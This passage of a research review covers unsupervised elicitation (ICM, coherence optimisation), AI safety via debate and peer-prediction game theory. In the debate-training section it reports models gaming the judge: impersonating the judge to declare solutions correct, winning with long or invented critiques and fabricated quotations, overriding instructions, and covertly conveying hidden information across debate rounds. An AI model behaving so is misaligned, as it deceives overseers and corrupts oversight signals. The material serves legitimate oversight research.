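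The researcher supplies simple rules for what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to a question can't both be true. This rule penalises the last two columns, which make both Canberra and Sydney the capital of Australia. It does not penalise the "best-known city" column, so only the model's understanding of the word "True" counts against that column.

The penalty is small compared with the first term. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50, so with natural logarithms, raising one label's probability from 90% to 94% adds about 2.2 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts 2. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

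### Adding and repairing labels

A set of 1,000 statements has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts by giving random labels to a few statements, typically eight. At each step it picks a statement, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, given the statements labelled so far. If the new label contradicts that of another statement, the algorithm tries every consistent pair of labels for the two statements and keeps the highest-scoring pair.

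The algorithm repairs contradictions before deciding whether to accept a label. Suppose the set already contains the Sydney statement labelled "True", and the search reaches the Canberra statement. If the algorithm scored the Canberra statement as "True" immediately, the contradiction would count against this correct label. Instead, it can first change the Sydney label to "False" and then score the corrected set.

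ICM accepts any change that raises the total score. It also accepts some changes that lower the score, which lets the search abandon a poor early set of labels. It accepts a drop of Δ points with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search continues. With the published settings, the probability of accepting a 5-point drop is 61% at the first step and about 2% after 1,000 steps.

ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong. A CCS probe doesn't show which end of its direction means "true", but ICM uses words whose meaning the model has already learned. The contradiction rule also helps, because two different answers can both be false but can't both be true.

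### Results close to training on correct labels

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models that learned from different sets of labels. The GSM8K task is to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. The last task is to choose which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man.

| Task | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
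|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K verification | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct) |

On Alpaca, ICM's labels were better than human ones, but each human training label came from one person, while the test compared the model with the majority view of four people. The blog task is a clearer example of a model containing information that people can't easily supply. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM.

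Wen and colleagues also reversed some of the correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. Models learned less from this set than from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, even the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task better.

That understanding also limits the method. In another test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, as would any search without labels, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem.

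The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had ICM label 5,000 comparisons between responses, then used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores responses. The original search was too slow for such long texts, so they divided the comparisons into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out.

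An assistant trained with this reward model scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they do not measure whether the responses were correct.

The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was still better at judging responses directly. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, it scored higher on average than the ICM version, which scored 0.79. On two difficult parts of the test, it reached 0.66, while most reward models were close to chance.

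### Simpler methods recover most of the gain

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM matter. They measured how far each method closed the gap between a base model shown no examples and one shown many correctly labelled examples. Prompts with randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap, presumably because even wrongly labelled examples make the task and its format clearer.

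They also tried *bootstrapping*, which uses the model's predictions from one round as labelled examples in the next round's prompts. Combined with repairs to contradictory labels, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, but it never calculates that quantity. On these datasets, the original scoring formula may therefore add little to what can be achieved with methods that need much less compute.

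When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels gained about ten percentage points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that larger training runs teach a model something new, whereas label-free methods only bring out what it has already learned.

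Two of the original results also need qualification. For TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule used the correct labels, because it required answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels matched. If the model labeled one answer false with high confidence, the rule could therefore determine the labels of others on which its confidence was low. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base model was correct about 75% of the time without examples, compared with the 65% originally reported. They think a difference in prompts may partly explain the gap.

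They could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. A developer without the correct answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop the search. But Wen and colleagues reported that one co-author had replicated their findings with separate code and a different model, so the method's reliability remains uncertain.

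### Predictable across questions or across agents

Both ICM and peer prediction reward predictability, but peer prediction compares different agents' answers to the same question, while ICM compares one model's labels for different questions. Peer prediction might reward Alice's answer "Canberra" because it helps predict Bob's answer, while ICM might accept "Canberra" because it fits the model's labels for Ottawa and Toronto.

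ICM can therefore work with a single model and needs no honest peers, but it also has no second source of information. If the model's false beliefs fit together, comparing its labels will not expose them, whereas a peer with different knowledge might.

Peer prediction also subtracts the log-probability that Bob's answer had before anyone saw Alice's, so she scores zero when her answer adds no information. ICM has no such subtraction. If all the other labels are "True", the model will confidently predict another "True", whatever the statement is, so labelling every statement "True" can score highly.

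ICM relies on its contradiction rules to exclude this outcome. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA. A researcher with a collection of unrelated claims might have no contradictions to list.

Like CCS, ICM leaves the model fixed and doesn't reward anyone for a report, so incentives matter only once a developer trains a reward model on ICM's labels. An assistant trained with that reward model then gets a higher reward for whatever the labels favoured, whether or not it is true.

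### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In their example, a model gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries (also 35% to 30%). But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so it is the most coherent answer.

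An efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable messages, so the most coherent set of answers also has the shortest description. The mayonnaise pair takes about 1.7 bits, and the mustard and ketchup pair takes about 2.5. Preferring short descriptions is a form of *regularisation*, which penalises complicated solutions so that a method doesn't fit accidents in a small sample.

ICM's formula differs slightly in that it predicts each answer from *all* the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose one person in a thousand puts chocolate sauce on both foods, and nobody puts it on only one. Each choice then predicts the other perfectly, so this pair gets the highest possible mutual predictability, the same as mayonnaise on both, but its coherence is only about −10. ICM's formula alone could favour an improbable set of beliefs if they supported one another strongly enough. According to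 the theory, the two measures should nearly agree when a set contains many loosely related questions.

The theory's main accuracy guarantee assumes that some answers are known. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set of answers is about as accurate overall as it is on N randomly chosen questions with known answers. The difference is at most

√( ( 2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ) ) / 2N )

where L is the set's description length in bits. If N is 1,000, δ is 5% and L is 100, the difference is at most 32 percentage points. If L is 1,000, the limit exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

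Under Theorem 5.5, the best distribution for defining the description length is the one closest to the distribution that generated the data. The researchers argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation. The theorem applies only when δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is far larger than the expected description length. For a description of 100 bits, δ must be far below 10⁻³⁰. Even if log₂(1/δ) is only ten times the description length, the guarantee is vacuous unless the method has more than 2,000 known answers.

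The result therefore concerns extremely unlikely outcomes, and it maximises a lower limit on accuracy, not accuracy itself. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues acknowledge both points, and they have not compared coherence with other forms of regularisation in experiments. They explain methods without labels by proposing that pretraining has already supplied the known answers. They also conjecture conditions under which optimising coherence alone should have the same effect as using the labels too, but support this with a heuristic argument, not a proof.

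They describe bootstrapping as an approximation to coherence optimisation, ICM as closely related to it and debate as an "exact instance" of it. In this form of debate, one copy of a model argues for a proposition and another argues against it, and each repeatedly rewrites its argument in response to the other's. The process tends towards pairs of arguments to which the model assigns a high joint probability. It has no judge, verdict or reward for winning, so the result does not cover debates in which a model earns a reward for convincing a judge.

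A set of answers can also be coherent and false. The researchers reply that most false belief systems contradict the pretraining text, which makes them improbable. They add that the true answers must be more coherent than the average set of answers the model would produce. Otherwise, the method may settle on a set that is coherent but false.

One of their experiments shows how a pattern unrelated to accuracy can come to dominate a set of answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions in light of one another. By the end, it answered the scientific questions in an emotional style and described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers call this setup lightly cherry-picked, and they measured only the style of the answers, not whether they were correct.

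In a separate test, a model with 1 billion parameters improved from 24.9% to 35.6% on school mathematics problems after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires knowing the correct answers.

### When other patterns are easier to find than truth

Standard benchmarks may make coherence look like a better guide to truth than it is. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on data with more prominent patterns. They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM. They also tested probes, including CCS, and used the correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", so the figures for those probes overstate how well they would do without labels.

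The first tests used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers chose one solution in each pair at random and gave it an irrelevant feature. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within two when it was a change of tense. The professor's opinion was probably the most prominent of these features to the model.

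Political statements produced a more serious failure. The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and in this test their factual accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. Although the prompt asked for factual correctness, the labels from almost every method matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. Bootstrapping was one of these methods, which suggests that ICM might fail the same way, since labels that follow political leaning are easy to predict from one another.

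Another task was to label whether online comments were sexually explicit. Every label-free method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping avoided this distraction but not the earlier one, and a developer without labels could not tell whether it had avoided the distraction in a given case.

Probes trained only on wrong solutions did about as well as probes trained on a balanced set, or better, while probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse. Both kinds of imbalance should have made the probes worse. If every solution is wrong, for example, every "Yes" text is false, so the normalisation that CCS and PCA use should remove the information about truth along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Canavan and colleagues do not explain why the two imbalanced sets gave different results.

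In the last test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct label. A good method would give the political claims scores near the middle. To check this, the researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from within the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / Var(all scores)

Here M is the set of mathematics scores, and the two kinds of statement have equal weight. The result is 100% if every political claim gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two kinds of statement have identical distributions of scores. The result was below 60% for every label-free method, even though some of these methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

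Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct, and that some other methods mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Label-free scores can therefore indicate high confidence even when a question has no right answer.

The researchers hoped that combining many probes would help, since truth might be prominent in some directions even if it wasn't the most prominent overall. They combined 128 or 256 directions, either random or ranked highest by PCA. In one version, each new direction kept its sign if it agreed with the current group on more than half of the examples, and was reversed otherwise. Another version used easy labelled examples to weight the directions.

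On LIAR, only the PCA ensembles matched factual correctness better than they matched political leaning. On the online comments, they still picked up the distracting feature. Voting among directions strengthens whatever most of them share, which on those comments was apparently toxicity.

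## Debate before a judge

Peer prediction, majority voting and coherence methods all favour answers that fit with something else, whereas debate rewards an agent for winning an argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game in five steps:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
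4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most useful true information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The agents play many such games during training. Afterwards, a developer can stop at the second step and use the agent's answer without running a debate. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force an agent to defend a falsehood. Many experiments instead assign one agent the wrong answer.

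In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather, because each agent uses its turns on the objection it thinks will decide the debate. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, since Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. A debate can therefore be short even when a full list of the arguments would be enormous.

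The case for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that their 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum reward without formally analysing the game.

Some researchers use the word "debate" for a different method, in which several models answer a question, discuss their answers in turn and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes this from debate before a judge. The models in such a discussion do not have opposing rewards, so none gains by finding the flaw in another's answer. The method is closer to majority voting, except that the models discuss their answers before voting, so their votes are not independent.

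### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate longer debates with the task of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She must split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to 19. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Correct count | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves |
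|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 | 11 and 8 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 57–64 | 2 | 3 | 2 and 1 |
| 57–60 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 57–58 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 57 | 0 | 1 | none |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 57 is prime. The judge sees that 57 is 3 × 19, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up, so the error must be in one half or the other at every stage. If she had given the correct counts throughout, she would have won the final check whichever ranges Bob challenged.

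The judge checks six sums and one number instead of 64 numbers. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n rounds, so a range of about a million takes 20.

The same idea gives a general result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, meaning one whose running time is polynomial (it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question q if

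there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". With a polynomial number of exchanges, debates cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast judge who can only check one agent's proposed answer covers NP, which researchers believe is much smaller.

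According to the theorem, every PSPACE problem has a fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. This assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the example of counting primes, Bob could count the primes in each range himself, so he always knew which half to challenge. On harder questions, he may not know. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and credit it to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes. The problem arose on its own in earlier experiments with debate.

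Their example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. Suppose the number has 600 digits and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Both agents know that one of these ten statements is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the chance that his range contains a factor is one in a million, and almost 300 rounds remain.

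Here lying is much easier than refuting the lie, even though both agents know the correct answer. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that Bob has enough computing power to find the factor.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) describes a protocol in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. For example, a programmer would have to document every part of a program in advance, instead of answering only the one objection a reviewer raises.

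*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the shorter format and changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. In the last round, the human judges the remaining claim directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she didn't. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers. In earlier rounds, Bob's newer estimates replace the human's verdict, so he loses when he contradicts himself in the direction Alice predicted.

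With the 600-digit number, Bob knows that one of the ten statements is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the human could check a range directly. If Alice says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the range contains no factor and loses 0.9 when it contains one. She doesn't know where the factor is, so she averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Alice also gets a small reward for matching Bob's opening estimate of the answer, and on average she earns the most from it by answering correctly.

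The theorem shows that, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her gains from false claims. Bob's strategy needs more computing power than Alice's, and the bound on his computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the method needs steps with only a few subclaims.

### Both new protocols need stable arguments

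Bob's new freedom to be uncertain creates a problem for honest provers. If a conclusion depends on a hundred subclaims all being true, Bob can lower each probability slightly and make the whole argument look doubtful, without making a large error anywhere. Prover-estimator debate therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

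chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 99 essential steps has a ρ of 99, because an error in any one of them invalidates the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined ρ incorrectly in an early version of their paper, which led to an error in the main theorem. Their July 2026 revision corrects it.

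Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false claim, so the protocol errs toward rejecting claims, including some true ones for which Alice has only an unstable argument. Many mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, and the researchers suggest checking those in Lean and using debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best response to it, which game theorists call a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler protocol.

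Alice again splits her claim, and this time she says which subclaims are true. Bob calculates the argument's ρ, which Li and colleagues identify with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. If ρ exceeds a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more to the conclusion. Alice must defend that subclaim in the same way, and this repeats until the debate reaches one that the human can check.

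Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most of the 99 don't. At most 49 can support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one of those by picking at random from her 66. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper could reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only one in fifty. Under a limit of 4, she would lose for relying on such a narrow majority, even if she were right.

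With d levels of subclaims, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 99³, or almost a million, human judgements.

Dividing a proof into smaller pieces doesn't get around the stability condition. Alice could split a 64-step proof in half six times, and each split would have a ρ of only 2. But Bob's chance of reaching a single faulty step would be 1/2⁶, or 1 in 64, the same as if he picked a step at random. Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower limit on the number of verdicts needed. If a protocol can get information about human judgement only through verdicts, and the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, that number grows at least as fast as ρᵈ.

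In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question separately. But "honest" means agreeing with the human's verdicts on the smallest claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate define correctness by such verdicts. If the human's verdicts are wrong, the protocol will reproduce the mistakes.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

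A debater that wins honestly can usually choose among several accurate arguments. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the correct answer is yes. A debater could win by citing only one manufacturer's studies, which would also leave the judge with a good impression of that company. An opponent whose only aim is to change the verdict gains nothing by objecting to this choice of studies.

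*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows mathematically that, in the protocol it analyses, a debater can convey information about a second, unrelated matter while still meeting the required standard of accuracy and a target chance of winning. The amount conveyed in each round may be small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes looking for small deviations that persist across rounds, which limits this particular strategy but gives the judge more work. The extra information may not matter to a developer who uses debate only to produce a yes-or-no training label, but it matters more when people read the transcripts and act on them.

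### Experiments with judges who lack information

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image and claimed different digits. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick the most convincing of the nine wrong digits. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest agent's win rate dropped to 74.4%. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels, so the experiment tested selective evidence more than false statements.

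The best-known experiment with language models has a similar structure. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from a baseline of 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Part of the gain came from debaters quoting the story to a judge who hadn't read it, and later experiments found that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the text.

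Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) removed this difference in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, which added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than judges who answered alone. The comparison with an adviser can also make debate look better than it is, because the experimenters often make the adviser argue for an answer it would not have chosen.

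### Newer models as debaters

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* addresses that complaint. One model proposes a solution it believes in, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and both sets of arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything does badly:

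| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The two small changes are within statistical error, and the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, tending to summarise what the critic said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could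 measure both conditions before relying on debate.

Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and one critique gave most of the benefit. This doesn't fit well with the theory that debate works by narrowing a disagreement over many rounds. The likely reason is that a flaw in a program is often easy to show once someone has found it, for example with a single input that makes the program fail.

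People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

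The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own significance test does not support this claim (p = 1.0). A weighted vote among several people gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

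Model judges started with much higher accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. When a judge already answers most questions correctly, a debate has fewer errors to correct and a persuasive false argument can overturn more correct answers.

### Using the verdict as a training reward

Most of these experiments leave the debaters unchanged, but the 2018 proposal was meant to train them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model played both Alice, who solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each player's reward was their share of the votes. If six votes favoured Alice,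 she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

When Alice was trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while her rewards kept rising. She had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge and declared her solution correct. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points because, as with ICM, a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

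Debaters still had an incentive to manipulate the judge. In early runs, Bob won almost every game by writing very long critiques, which the judge found convincing whether or not they were right. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably lead the debaters to exploit the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026) in which accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

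The rewards also overrode the debaters' instructions. Training brought Alice back to about the same peak accuracy as before, even when her prompt instructed her to give wrong answers. Bob learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, since he got no reward for agreeing.

A second test used a judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore help mainly when the judge can't check an objection itself, which is the situation debate is meant for.

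Finally, the researchers trained Bob with the correct answers, rewarding him for leading the judge to the right verdict on Alice's solutions. He improved only slowly. A separate test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so convincing this judge was harder for him than recognizing the truth.

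## Rewards for agreeing compared with rewards for winning

Suppose Alice and Bob both know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and both know that "Sydney" is the answer most people would expect. Since they already know the truth, only the reward affects what they choose to report. Under output agreement, each earns a point if their answers match. In each cell below, Alice's payoff comes first and Bob's second:

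| | Bob reports "Canberra" | Bob reports "Sydney" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice reports "Canberra" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice reports "Sydney" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both giving the false answer "Sydney", and the two equilibria earn the same reward. If each agent expects the other to pick the obvious answer, both will pick it without communicating, even if it is false.

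Now suppose they debate, and the winner takes a point from the loser. If they give the same answer, there is nothing to debate and both get zero. If they disagree, the judge picks the true answer 80% of the time, so the agent defending it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average:

| | Bob reports "Canberra" | Bob reports "Sydney" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alice reports "Canberra" | 0, 0 | 0.6, −0.6 |
| Alice reports "Sydney" | −0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

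The only equilibrium is for both agents to report "Canberra". If both reported "Sydney", either could gain 0.6 by switching to the truth. The two payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so no agreement to mislead the judge can make both agents better off.

This result depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge picked the true answer only 40% of the time, the agent defending it would lose 0.2 on average, and the only equilibrium would be for both agents to report "Sydney". Under a zero-sum reward, the agents can't both gain from misleading, but the reward favours the truth only if the judge is right more often than wrong when they disagree.

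### One value or several

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a single *value*, the average payoff that each side can secure however well the other plays. All the equilibria of such a game pay this value. To see why, write u for Alice's payoff and suppose that (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both equilibria. Bob can't gain by switching from b to b′ when Alice plays a, and Alice can't gain by switching from a′ to a when Bob plays b′. Therefore

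u(a, b) ≤ u(a, b′) ≤ u(a′, b′)

Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the opposite inequalities, so all these payoffs are equal. The equilibria are also interchangeable, so Alice can play her part of one while Bob plays his part of another, and neither gets a lower payoff. In the coordination game, by contrast, both get zero if Alice plays for the "Canberra" equilibrium and Bob plays for "Sydney".

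A game with a single value can still have equilibria with different answers. If the judge is right exactly half the time, the reward is zero in every cell of the debate table, so every cell is an equilibrium, including the one where both agents report "Sydney".

### Why paying the most is not enough

Designers of peer prediction rules have tried to solve the coordination problem by giving the honest equilibrium the highest reward. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows how to modify Miller's mechanism to do this when each signal has two possible values. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that when the centre doesn't know the agents' prior, a large class of rules can't reward honesty strictly more than certain equilibria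 in which agents relabel their signals, such as by swapping "true" and "false".

Agents may not answer honestly even when they would earn the most by all doing so. Suppose Alice and Bob each earn two points if they both give the true answer, "Canberra", and one point if they both say "Sydney". If Alice thinks there is only a 20% chance that Bob will tell the truth, she expects 0.4 points from "Canberra" and 0.8 from "Sydney". She expects more from telling the truth only if she thinks that chance is above one third.

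*Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, uses this idea to measure robustness. In replicator dynamics, strategies that earn more than average become more common in a population. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting populations that converge to it. In the example, the truthful basin covers two-thirds of the possible starting populations. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), the earlier findings showed that useful equilibria are less robust under output agreement than under rules that compare answers to several questions.

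They are more critical of output agreement in their own analysis. In their example, a grader's impression of an essay is the sum of a shared component and a personal error, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The teacher asks graders to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only about a 48% chance that a peer's is also above 0.1, so "low" is more likely to match. If graders like her switch to "low", the effective threshold rises to, say, 0.13, which gives graders just above the new threshold the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone reports "low".

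Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction, which subtracts matches between answers to different questions, reverses this drift. It rewards a grader for reporting "high" whenever a peer is more likely than usual to report "high". Here 48% is slightly above the usual 47%, so the threshold falls until it reaches zero, the average impression. The reports stay informative, but the teacher can't set a higher standard for "high".

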